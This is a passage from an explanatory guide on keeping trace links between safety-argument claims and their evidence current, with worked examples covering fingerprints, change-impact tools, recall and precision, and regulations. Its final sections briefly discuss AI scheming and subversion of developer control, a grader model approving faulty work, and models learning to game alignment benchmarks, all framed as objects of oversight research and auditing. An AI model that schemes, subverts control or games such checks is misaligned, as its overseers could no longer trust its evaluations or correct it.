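A reworded requirement is harder to handle than a removed one. In the same example, someone changes SWR-101 from checking a reading's range to checking its range and unit. The identifier stays the same, so the code still compiles even though it doesn't check units, and ReqToCode has to rely on dates. The requirement changed on 18 February 2026 and the code last changed on 29 January, so the tool reports a possible mismatch. If a developer then reformatted the file, the code would be newer than the requirement,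 and the report would presumably disappear even though nobody had added the unit check.

The compiler also can't check whether code that refers to a requirement meets it. The paper includes no experiment. Its evidence from practice is that the method's tool, Ariadne, uses the method to trace its own requirements.

A dataset or an evaluation run has no compiler, but the scripts that put a new version into service can do a similar job. Before each release, the pharmacy's script could open the log behind each evidence node and compare the fingerprints in it with those in the release manifest. It would accept the evidence only if

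$$h_{\text{tested}}(a) = h_{\text{released}}(a)$$

for every artifact *a* that the evidence was produced from and that is part of the release. If someone had edited the system prompt since the test, the two fingerprints would differ and the script would refuse the release.

The script should compare only the artifacts that the result depends on, which the "produced from" links list. The pharmacy deliberately tested its model with the output filter off, so a script that required identical configurations would reject valid evidence.

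A refusal on release day also comes late, so a warning should come first, when a colleague proposes the edit to the prompt, as in ReqToCode. If a correction has to go out before anyone can repeat 500 questions, for instance because the current prompt is causing harm, a named person should be able to override the refusal for, say, seven days. The override needs an end date because people would otherwise ignore the refusal as they ignore other warnings.

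Providers can change their models between the pharmacy's releases, so the same comparison should run daily against the live system. For a model behind an API, it can cover only the model's ID.

### Suspect links

Most edits don't justify blocking a release, but somebody should still look at them. A *suspect link* is one that a tool has flagged for human review because the content at one end changed after someone last confirmed the link. Open-source tools such as Doorstop and the Trustable Software Framework use fingerprints to find them. For the link between the pharmacy's 2% claim and its definition of "names a dose", the process would look like this:

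1. An employee confirms the link, and the tool stores the fingerprints of the claim's wording, `c81a…`, and of the definition, `08bb…`.
2. Whenever someone saves a change, the tool computes both fingerprints again.
3. A colleague adds "half a tablet" to the definition. Its fingerprint becomes `e3d7…`, so the tool marks the link as suspect.
4. Someone compares the old and new definitions and decides what to do. In this case, the judge model has to grade the stored answers again.
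5. Once that is done, the employee confirms the link, and the tool stores the new fingerprint with a name and date.

The tool can't check that anyone did step 4, so an overworked team could confirm 200 suspect links at once. Asking for a one-sentence explanation of each link makes this harder and gives a later reviewer something to judge.

Fingerprints also change after edits that don't matter, such as a corrected comma. A tool can ignore spacing and line breaks in text that only people read, but not in a system prompt, where they are part of the model's input.

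The October log's content never changes, but the log can become outdated when the system prompt changes. To detect this, the pharmacy can add a link to the *live* system prompt by file name and store the fingerprint of the prompt it tested, `4be1…`. When the website gets a new prompt in November, the file no longer matches the fingerprint and the link becomes suspect. The check works because the file name can lead to new content, which would be a weakness in a citation.

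### Arguments that re-evaluate themselves

A changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the change matters. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) use a tool to test that directly. They store arguments and artifacts in the SACM format and attach a small program, such as a query or a proof, to the artifact that an evidence node cites. When someone evaluates the argument, the tool opens each cited file, runs its program and marks the nodes whose check fails.

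They tried this on an autonomous underwater vehicle that does maintenance work in an enclosed pond. One query reads a spreadsheet of component failures in the power supply of a proximity sensor and computes

$$1 - \frac{\text{rate of dangerous failures that no safety mechanism catches}}{\text{total failure rate of the safety-related parts}}$$

In the paper's spreadsheet excerpt, the safety-related parts fail 129 times per billion hours, and 8.5 of those failures are dangerous and uncaught. The result is 1 − 8.5/129 = 93.4%, above the 90% target. Suppose an engineer replaces the inductor, which fails 15 times per billion hours, with a cheaper one that fails 50 times. The result drops to 88.4%, and the tool marks the evidence node the next time it runs.

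However, the query relies on the numbers in the spreadsheet. One of them is the share of the microcontroller's memory faults that error correction catches, listed as 99%. If the true share were 90%, the correct result would be 86.4%, but the query would still return 93.4%. Someone would have to test the memory to discover the error.

Another evidence node cites a proof that the vehicle's safety controller can never deadlock, or get stuck in a state it can't leave. Wei and colleagues inserted an error to show how the tool handles a failed proof. The error made the proof fail, and the tool marked the node. They don't measure how many real errors the tool would find.

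They also checked every 50 milliseconds, in a simulation of the vehicle at work, whether the sensor's readings stayed within plausible limits. An impossible distance would fail this check. But a sensor that never reported anything would pass, because the readings start at zero, which is within the limits, and the rule ignores the time stamp.

Three engineers each built the argument for the power supply using a different method. The work took 505 minutes with documents alone, 262 with general modelling tools and 87 with the ACCESS tool. The largest difference was in verifying the artifacts and evaluating the argument, which took 380 minutes with documents and 4 with ACCESS. Because only one engineer used each method, the results cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the person.

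#### Rerunning only what a change affects

Rerunning every check takes little compute when the checks are queries, but much more when they are driving simulations or long evaluation runs. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, try to avoid unnecessary reruns for a self-parking car. They write the argument as logical rules that list each claim's inputs and outputs. The Evidential Tool Bus, a program that connects verification tools, uses these rules to determine which claims a change affects.

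In the example, someone changes a requirement. Four claims use the requirements directly, so the tool always re-establishes them. Five others use only the formal specifications that another step derives from the requirements. The tool doesn't need to re-establish these if the derived specifications stay the same, for example when the change only corrects a spelling mistake.

This saving is harder to get with a language model, because two runs of the same test rarely give identical logs. If the pharmacy compared fingerprints of the logs, almost every rerun would look like a change. It would have to compare conclusions instead, such as whether the failure rate is still at most 2%.

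The trial illustrates the method with one testing tool connected, and it doesn't measure how many affected claims the method finds. The published list of affected claims also omits three claims about the whole system, including one based on simulated driving scenarios, although the rules for those claims take the same specifications as input.

#### Recording evidence during the build

In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) address the earlier problem of people forgetting to record where a result came from. Their plugins run testing tools at every build and record each result with the commit and the tool's settings. The researchers demonstrated this on a basic Java project and described it as work in progress.

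One of the published records shows why the settings matter. It lists 885 generated tests and none that revealed an error, but it also shows that the tool was set not to output tests that reveal errors, so their absence isn't evidence that the code is correct. The record also describes the changes to the code as "local", which presumably means that the commit doesn't fully identify the code. The plugin flagged neither problem, but it recorded enough for a reader to notice them.

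The same project analysed the requirements of a module that brings a drone down safely after a failure. The tool found no contradictions but reported gaps, such as a missing command for when GPS works and the battery is above the warning level. Shankar and colleagues explain that these gaps were not faults in the system, because the tool had examined each kind of failure separately and other requirements cover normal flight.

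The team found a more serious problem while writing the requirements in a formal language. A drone with a low battery was supposed to return to its launch site, but it couldn't do that without GPS. The team added a rule that the drone should land immediately if its battery is low and it has no GPS.

#### Mistakes in the checks

Automatic checks can contain mistakes too. In *ACCESS*, a rule meant to check transitions t4, t5 and t6 looks up t4, t6 and t7 instead. In the valet parking trial, the published code reads the car's permitted operating conditions from the file that contains the specifications. These may be slips in the printed examples, but in a working system, a check that reads the wrong file could pass for years. Each check should therefore have its own fingerprint and link, and someone should see it fail at least once before relying on it.

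### Renewing the evidence

Detection produces a queue of evidence to renew, usually faster than staff can work through it. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a way to manage the queue, using a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store as their example:

1. After a change, staff collect the differences between the versions, the logs, any incident reports and the claims that monitoring has reopened.
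2. They follow the trace links and classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain.
3. Claims whose evidence is postponed, missing or in doubt carry the mark "deferred evidence".
4. Staff rank the invalid and uncertain claims by how critical they are to safety and how much work the new evidence will take, which someone estimated when writing the argument. They then choose between a proof, a simulation and a manual review.
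5. When the new evidence arrives, they change the mark to "evidence provided" and raise the version number of the node.

The ranking should not depend only on how long each recheck takes. Suppose the bank has edited its judge prompt and its staff have 20 hours a week for rechecks. If they start with the quickest items, they will repeat the fraud test and the disclosure test in 14 hours and leave the 20-hour comparison with human graders for later. If another change arrives every week, they may never get to the comparison, even though the fraud and disclosure claims both depend on the judge being accurate. Every deferred item needs a deadline, and until someone renews the evidence, the claims that depend on it should not count as supported.

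Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only part of this. When someone saves a file of properties to check, such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone, their plugin reruns the analysis and rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. People still insert the marks and cost estimates by hand, and the tools for renewing evidence after deployment are future work.

The plugin monitors the properties file, so editing only the model of the robot would apparently not trigger it. Regeneration can also make the argument look sound when the result has become worse. If the probability of entering a forbidden zone rises from 1% to 10%, the plugin can put the new figure into the argument, but someone has to decide whether 10% is acceptable.

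### Comparing two versions

*Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Agrawal, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) presents Safety Artifact Forest Analysis (SAFA), which helps teams that return to their safety argument only after months of changes. SAFA starts from a hazard, such as a mid-air collision between two drones, and builds an *artifact tree* by following trace links to the requirements, design, code and tests that are supposed to prevent it. It builds one tree for the last approved version and one for the new version, then combines them into a *delta tree* that shows additions in green, deletions in red and modifications in blue. It also adds warnings and suggests what to inspect.

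SAFA was evaluated on two versions of Dronology, a system that coordinates small drones for tasks such as search and rescue. The code grew from 49,400 lines in the first version to 73,591 in the second. Two researchers who knew the system well identified the changes that could affect its safety, and SAFA displayed all of those changes with suitable warnings.

In the user study, ten people with industry experience each assessed six hazards, three with the delta tree and three with the two artifact trees side by side. They identified 80.6% of the potential problems using the side-by-side trees. With the delta tree, they noticed every highlighted change and took less time, and nine of the ten preferred it.

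The comparison is somewhat biased toward the delta tree, because the separate trees didn't show edits within a source file. It also measures whether people notice a change, which is easier than deciding whether the change is safe. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) gives an example of the harder task. A drone must fetch data about restricted airspace while it flies autonomously. The old design did this continuously, and the new one does it only when the drone plans a new flight path, which uses fewer resources. The delta tree shows the replacement clearly, but an analyst still has to work out whether an area could become restricted while the drone is on its way there.

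Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore want developers to explain such changes when they make them and describe the alternatives they considered. An analyst who reads "saves battery; airspace rules never change during a flight" at least knows which assumption to check. Without the explanation, the analyst may have to find the developer months later and ask.

### Recovering links with language models

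If nobody recorded a link, a language model can suggest one by reading the artifacts. Such systems typically search for the passages most similar to a requirement, then use the model to decide which are related to it. TVR does this for car requirements, and LiSSA for links between requirements more generally. *ReqToCode* cites an accuracy of 98.87% for TVR on industrial data, but that figure is for checking whether given links are correct, which is easier than finding unknown ones.

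Accuracy is also a poor measure when almost all possible links are wrong. Suppose the pharmacy has 3,000 possible pairs of a node and an artifact, and 60 of them are real links. A program that suggests nothing is right about 2,940 pairs, so its accuracy is 98%. Another program finds 48 of the real links and suggests 40 false ones:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all pairs it judges correctly | (48 + 2,900) / 3,000 | 98.3% |
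| Precision: share of its suggestions that are correct | 48 / 88 | 54.5% |
| Recall: share of the real links that it finds | 48 / 60 | 80% |

The second program is far more useful than the first, although their accuracy is almost the same. Recall matters most for a safety argument, because each of the 12 links the second program failed to find could later lead to a missed node. Precision determines how many suggestions staff must reject. A team should measure recall and precision on its own artifacts before relying on a tool, because the results depend strongly on details such as the wording of the model's instructions.

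Even a correct suggestion is weaker evidence than a link that someone recorded at the time. Suppose the pharmacy ran the same 500 questions on two versions of its prompt on the same afternoon. The first run gave 2%, the second gave 3%, and the figure in the claim is 2%. A language model will probably link the claim to the first run because the numbers match. But if the website uses the prompt from the second run, a reader could accept that link without noticing that the 2% came from a different prompt. A link recorded on the day would show which run the staff meant to rely on and which prompt they intended to release.

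Recovery also can't restore information that nobody stored. If the harness didn't log the temperature setting, a model can infer that it was 0.7 because other runs used 0.7, but that inference is not a record of what happened. If the log contains a file's fingerprint, searching for an exact match is better than using a language model to identify the file.

Recovered links are most useful as questions for people who know the system. For example, a model might flag that the assumption "customers write in English" has no link to the website's language setting, and an engineer can check this in a minute.

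### Which failures each method catches

| Method | Failures it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Code elements for requirements (ReqToCode) | Broken links; some shifted ones, by date; requirements with no code or tests | Code that refers to a requirement but doesn't meet it |
| Release script that compares fingerprints | Broken and shifted links; outdated ones if a recorded artifact differs from the release | Dependencies nobody recorded; silent changes by a provider |
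| Suspect links | Broken and shifted links; outdated ones if a link also watches the live version | Missing links; careless confirmations |
| Queries and proofs (ACCESS) | Broken links; shifted or outdated ones if the new content fails the check | Changes that the check doesn't examine; missing links |
| Evidential Tool Bus | Outdated results after an input changes | Inputs that nobody wrote into the rules |
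| Recording during the build (DesCert) | Prevents missing links between results, code and settings | Missing links from claims and assumptions |
| Planned regeneration | Outdated evidence, once someone or something reports the change | Changes that nobody reports |
| Delta trees (SAFA) | Broken and shifted links between two versions; missing artifacts that it expects | Dependencies outside the trees |
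| Recovery by language models | Missing links, and new targets for broken ones | Facts that nobody stored; plausible but wrong links |

All of these methods work from what people have recorded or written, so none of them can detect by itself that a result has lost its meaning if no recorded artifact has changed.

Suppose a new weight-loss drug comes in an injection pen, and customers start asking how many clicks to use. The model answers "18 clicks", which is a dose. The pharmacy's 500 questions don't mention pens, and its definition of a dose covers only milligrams, millilitres and tablets. The model, prompt and filter are unchanged, so the release script finds no difference and no link becomes suspect. A query on the log still returns 2% (40 of 2,000), and a language model that compares the claim with the log finds that they agree. But the claim may now be false for the questions customers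 actually ask.

The Dronology team had used a simulator as evidence that flight plans were safe. The simulator was accurate as long as the software sent drones a list of points to fly to, but a new version began sending speeds and directions to avoid collisions, which the simulator didn't reproduce correctly. The developers discovered this during their work and removed the simulations as evidence. Only after they did so could SAFA warn that the requirement lacked support.

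The pharmacy could find its problem by reading recent conversations or by writing new test questions from them. It could also have a language model read every conversation and report unfamiliar kinds of dose, but someone would have to check the accuracy of this new test of the live system, as they did for the judge model.

### A routine for a small team

The pharmacy can cover the most likely failures with a spreadsheet of links, two short scripts and a few appointments in the calendar:

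1. *With every test*, save the full log and add a row with the fingerprints of the log, the model ID, the prompt and the other artifacts it depends on.
2. *Every night*, run a script that recomputes the fingerprints, compares the tested configuration with the live one and creates a task for each difference. Each task goes to a named person.
3. *Before every release*, run the same comparison and refuse the release if evidence for the top claim is out of date, unless the person responsible for safety signs an override with an end date.
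4. *Every week*, send the provider's model a few fixed prompts and look for a clear change in its answers.
5. *Every month*, read 50 randomly chosen conversations about doses and go through the list of assumptions, checking the actual settings.
6. *Every quarter*, write new questions based on what customers have been asking, and test the system on them.

If 5% of dose questions were about injection pens, a random sample of 50 conversations would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. But the person reading the sample has to recognise it as a problem, so they should know the safety argument and not just look for rude answers. The monthly reading is also the easiest task to skip, because no script fails if nobody does it.

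### A routine for a large developer

A company that trains its own models has too many runs for a spreadsheet, but it can also record far more automatically:

1. The training and evaluation software records the links between datasets, weights, settings and logs. It doesn't accept a result as evidence if the code had uncommitted changes or if a fingerprint is missing.
2. Each item of evidence has a query that checks its result against the claim. The queries run for every candidate model, and the expensive tests run again on the exact version that the company plans to release.
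3. Each top-level claim has an owner, who ranks deferred evidence by risk and cost and sets deadlines. If the queue grows beyond what reviewers can handle in two weeks, the company delays new changes, as Anthropic did with its training tasks.
4. Before a release, safety staff compare it with the last approved version in a delta tree. Developers explain each change that affects a safety claim, and reviewers record why they accept it.
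5. A language model regularly suggests missing links, and engineers who know the artifacts confirm or reject them.
6. Monitoring measures the conditions that the argument assumes. For an offline test machine, this means trying to reach the internet from the machine itself, before each series of tests and whenever its network settings change.
7. A team that did not write the argument designs new tests from incidents and recent use. It can reopen a claim even if every link is intact.

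## Checking whether a set of trace links is good enough

A colleague, an auditor or a customer may have to judge whether a team's trace links are good enough. That person needs to see the argument, the links and the configuration of the live system. It also helps if they did not make the links, because someone who overlooked a dependency once will probably overlook it again.

### A review in four steps

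1. *Check that every item of evidence leads to a fixed identifier.* Open each link, compute the fingerprint of the file and compare it with the recorded one. A link fails if it leads to a folder, to an alias such as "latest" or to a file that has changed. A script can check all of the links, so there is no reason to take a sample. For a model behind an API, the reviewer can confirm only that the record contains a dated ID.
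2. *Compare the tested configuration with the deployed one.* Take the deployed configuration from the live system, because a release plan describes what someone intended. Every difference needs a written explanation, such as "filter off because this test measures the model alone". Until it has one, the evidence counts as out of date.
3. *Follow a sample of links in both directions*, from claims down to artifacts and from artifacts up to claims.
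4. *Plant known changes* in a copy of the records, and count how many of the affected nodes the links lead to.

In the third step, when tracing down from a claim, the reviewer should list what the claim seems to depend on before looking at its links. A reviewer who reads the recorded links first is likely to judge them complete, even if some are missing.

When tracing from artifacts up to the safety argument, the reviewer should pick artifacts from the live system. The spreadsheet of links lists only artifacts that already have links, so a sample from it can reveal wrong links but not unlinked artifacts.

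The pharmacy's 60 links to components are few enough to check one by one. In a set of thousands, a random sample gives an upper limit on the share of wrong links. If a reviewer checks 30 links and finds no mistake, up to about 10% of all the links could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 links without a mistake. The links below the most serious claims are worth checking in full, even if the rest are only sampled.

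### Recall and precision after planted changes

For the fourth step, the reviewer chooses some changes, and a person who knows the system lists the nodes that each one affects, without looking at the links. Someone else then traces the same changes through the links. If *K* is the set of nodes on the first list and *M* is the set that the links mark, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|M \cap K|}{|K|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|M \cap K|}{|M|}$$

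Here the two measures count nodes instead of suggested links, so missed nodes lower recall and false alarms lower precision.

Suppose the pharmacy's argument has ten nodes, leaving aside the inference step. C0 is the top claim. C1 is the claim about the model's 2%, C2 is the claim about the filter's 5%, and C3 is the claim that the filter works as well on this model's doses. E1, E2 and E3 are the test logs behind those three claims. A1 is the assumption that customers write in English, A2 is the assumption that they see only filtered answers, and X1 is the list of medicines. The reviewer plants four changes:

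| Planted change | Nodes it affects | Nodes the links mark |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | E1, E3, C1, C3, C0 | E1, E3, C1, C3, C0 |
| New filter threshold | E2, E3, C2, C3, C0 | E2, C2, C0 |
| Streaming turned on | A2, C0 | None |
| New apology for blocked answers | None | E2, C2, C0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **11, of which 8 are correct** |

Recall is 8/12, or 67%, and precision is 8/11, or 73%. Some misses occurred because somebody linked E3 to the model and the prompt but forgot the filter. The others occurred because A2 is linked to the filter's switch but not to the streaming setting. The false alarms occurred because E2 is linked to the filter's whole settings file, which includes the apology.

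Teams often report *coverage* instead, which is the share of nodes that have at least one link. The six nodes below the claims (the logs, the assumptions and the list) all have one, so the pharmacy's coverage is 100%. Unlike recall, coverage doesn't fall when a node that has one link is missing others. If those six nodes have 20 real dependencies in total, six links would give full coverage but record only 30% of the dependencies. The bank's release links also covered every node, but their recall over its four changes was only 40% (8 of the 20 affected nodes).

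The result depends heavily on which changes the reviewer plants. If all four had been edits to the system prompt, the same links would have scored 100% on both measures. A fair selection includes a setting that no test touched, a new tool, a replaced judge model and a change that went wrong in the past. The results for each change also belong in the review, since an average of 67% doesn't show that the links missed the streaming change completely.

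The list of affected nodes may be incomplete too. One check is to have two people write it independently. If one lists 10 nodes, the other lists 9 and they have 8 in common, they have found 11 between them. A standard estimate of the true number is 10 × 9 / 8, or about 11, so little seems to be missing. With only 5 in common, they would have found 14 nodes out of an estimated 18. The estimate is too low if both people tend to miss the same nodes, as two engineers from the same team may well do.

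A sensible pass mark depends on how much time is lost to a miss compared with a false alarm. With the pharmacy's earlier figures of 200 hours for a miss and 3 for a needless recheck, one miss is as bad as about 67 false alarms, so a reviewer should accept mediocre precision before low recall. Adding the two absent links would raise recall on these four changes to 100%, but the next review needs new changes because the team would have already used these four to correct the links.

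### What standards and laws require

Most rules require less than this. Many require only that a company keep records, some require links between artifacts, and few mention the claims that the artifacts support.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it reach the safety claims? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Up-to-date technical documentation, including dated and signed test reports, and automatic logs of events while the system operates | No, it requires records |
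| DO-178C (2011), for airborne software | Links in both directions between requirements and code, and between requirements, test cases, test procedures and results, with more detail for more critical software | No, the links stop at the requirements |
| HITRUST's draft requirement on AI models | A documented link between dataset version, pipeline configuration and model | No |
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), for road vehicles | Links from each safety requirement to its source, to the requirements or design that follow from it, and to its verification | Partly, since it also requires a safety case based on the documents from development |
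| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), for models with systemic risk | A report that justifies accepting the model's risks and names foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold | Yes, though it prescribes no format for the links |

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A company can find its exact date in the current text of the Act.

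The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it comes closest to requiring change impact analysis. A company that signs it agrees to update its report on a model when something materially undermines the justification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the models under the EU rules and those under California's frontier AI law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to reconsider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It also has to revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. The six-month check only has to be scheduled, but to notice that a new integration undermines a particular justification, someone needs a link between the two.

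HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, has the most explicit rule about AI artifacts. It requires that a company "explicitly documents a linkage" between the versions of the training data, the pipeline configuration and the resulting model. An assessor can sample the models released in the past year and check the documentation for this link. Under a separate HITRUST requirement, a company must document how it creates and manages its models, datasets, configurations and tools. The linkage requirement adds to this because a company could meet the separate requirement with four accurate lists and no way to connect them.

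Both requirements are drafts in HITRUST's *AI security requirements*, and the linkage requirement applies only to assessments that include the security of AI systems. HITRUST suggests the percentage of models with a documented link as a possible measure. This percentage measures only coverage, so a company could reach 100% with links that name the wrong dataset. The assessor would discover the error only by opening the dataset and comparing fingerprints.

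### What reviewers could not trace in a published argument

The April 2026 outside review of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming in Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a missing system model can prevent such a check from being completed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the published argument came without this model, a description of the parts of the assured system and how they fit together. It was therefore unclear whether the argument covers tools and guardrails, and nobody can carry out the second step of the procedure without knowing this.

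The argument is also vague about where the model would run. It covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell which teams would use the model, for what, or whether the term included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It is therefore unclear which deployment settings a link from such a claim should point to.

The reviewers also asked how long the argument stays valid, and why. According to Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google DeepMind assumes the same of models it develops before the next regular test. One model's evaluation runs then support claims about later, untested models. The reviewers object that developers deliberately improve some of these abilities because they make models more useful. They want the argument to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

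The most useful validity limit for trace links would name a model version and a deployment context, such as "valid for this version of the model with these tools, used by these teams". A script can check each part of that limit against the live system, unlike "valid for the near future".

The reviewers' finding is about what an outsider can trace, and it doesn't show that Google DeepMind's internal records are poor. Apart from some clarification of the top claim and comments on a draft, the reviewers had access only to public material. Google DeepMind may have a system model, a hazard analysis, risk estimates and the safety requirements that follow from them, but the reviewers say they don't know whether these documents exist.

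Comparing several developers' arguments is even harder because they use words differently. Lee and colleagues note that one team's "robustness claim" may mean something quite different from another's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. If that is right, some links have no proper claim to start from, and one has to be written before the link can be made.

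### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives guidelines for safety arguments about training itself. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards good results. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

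The documentation should cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases AI training safety guidelines"), describes several records that go with it:

- transcripts of every agent in training, evaluation and internal use, stored so that nobody can alter them
- a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently, to which the training team has to respond
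- a plan for pausing all affected training runs as soon as a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the argument
- after a serious incident, an account of the causes and of the improvements, which the company publishes

Auditors should also get enough access to verify the argument. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training") adds that developers should be able to easily trace everything a misaligned model was used for downstream, such as generating data or grading answers, so that they can undo the effects.

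Suppose a developer discovers that a model it used as a grader had been approving faulty work. Staff need links between artifacts that connect the model to the grades it gave, the grades to the training runs that used them, and those runs to the resulting weights. Planning a pause also requires links to the safety arguments. If someone finds a hole in a sandbox, they have to know which safety arguments assume the sandbox is sealed and which runs are continuing because of those arguments. Without these links, the company has to either pause every run or guess which ones to pause.

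The guidelines are recent. OpenAI is still putting them into practice and expects them to change. A good test would be to plant a fictitious security hole and see how long it takes to list the affected runs.

### Whether the effort belongs in testing

A sceptic could object that complete links make a weak argument look strong, and that the time spent creating them would be better spent on tests. This objection has some merit. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A claim based on such a benchmark could have perfect links to the weights, the test set and the grader, and still be false. A diagram with a green tick beside every node may even discourage people from asking whether the claim is true.

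A review should report separately whether the links lead to the right artifacts and whether those artifacts are good enough evidence. A recall of 95% is relevant only to the first judgement.

But more testing doesn't replace the links. If the pharmacy expands its test from 500 to 1,000 independent questions, the margin of error around the 2% shrinks from about 1.2 to 0.9 percentage points. If the system prompt has changed since the test, though, this more precise figure describes a system that is no longer in use. Staff could have detected the change in a second by comparing two fingerprints.

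The objection is much stronger against very fine links. The pharmacy would spend 1,000 hours a year on its 2,000 finest links, and it could do a great deal of testing in that time. To decide which links to keep, staff can remove a group of them from a copy of the records and trace the same planted changes again. If recall and precision hardly move over a varied set of changes, the group is probably not worth maintaining by hand. Links that the harness records automatically can stay, since deleting them saves nothing.

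### Checking confidential evidence

Another objection is that outsiders can't check links to artifacts they aren't allowed to see. Weights are valuable, test questions stop being useful once they leak, and transcripts may contain customers' data or instructions for attacks. Tang complains that nobody outside can confirm which system a developer tested, and this applies to most published safety arguments.

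The reviewers of the Gemini argument recommend *controlled disclosure*, the least demanding option. The developer states that further evidence exists, explains its role in the argument and, where possible, shows it to trusted reviewers. A developer could also publish the list of links without the files, giving each file's type, date and fingerprint. Outsiders could then see when a claim about the current model rests on a log from the previous one, although they couldn't judge the log itself. Attested evaluation runs would add proof that a result came from a particular model and test set.

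Outsiders can also take part in the planted-change test without seeing any weights. They choose the changes, the developer's staff trace them, and an auditor under a confidentiality agreement compares the marked nodes with an independent list. This requires access to the argument and to people who know the system, but not to the most sensitive files. Lee and colleagues propose two tools that could support this work. Government bodies or accredited third parties would use a validator to verify that evidence is authentic, and a registry would store verified safety arguments so that oversight organisations can trace changes.

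Some claims require much deeper access. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer must be able to make with confidence about *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
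4. The developer would detect reasoning about it.

An outside evaluator with access to the finished model could check the second claim. Checking the first requires access to every training task and reward, and checking the third requires all the logs of internal use. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with lasting, deep access.

OpenAI started a pilot of this kind in November 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that six Apollo evaluators were to spend four months at the company. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, has since complained that OpenAI limits their assessment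 to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI calls a mischaracterisation.

If Meinke is right, the evaluators can follow links for the first claim only within that part of the training. They would not see a reward for subversion at another stage, or the logs behind the third claim. Their report could still be useful, as long as it lists the links they couldn't follow and nobody cites it as support for all four claims.
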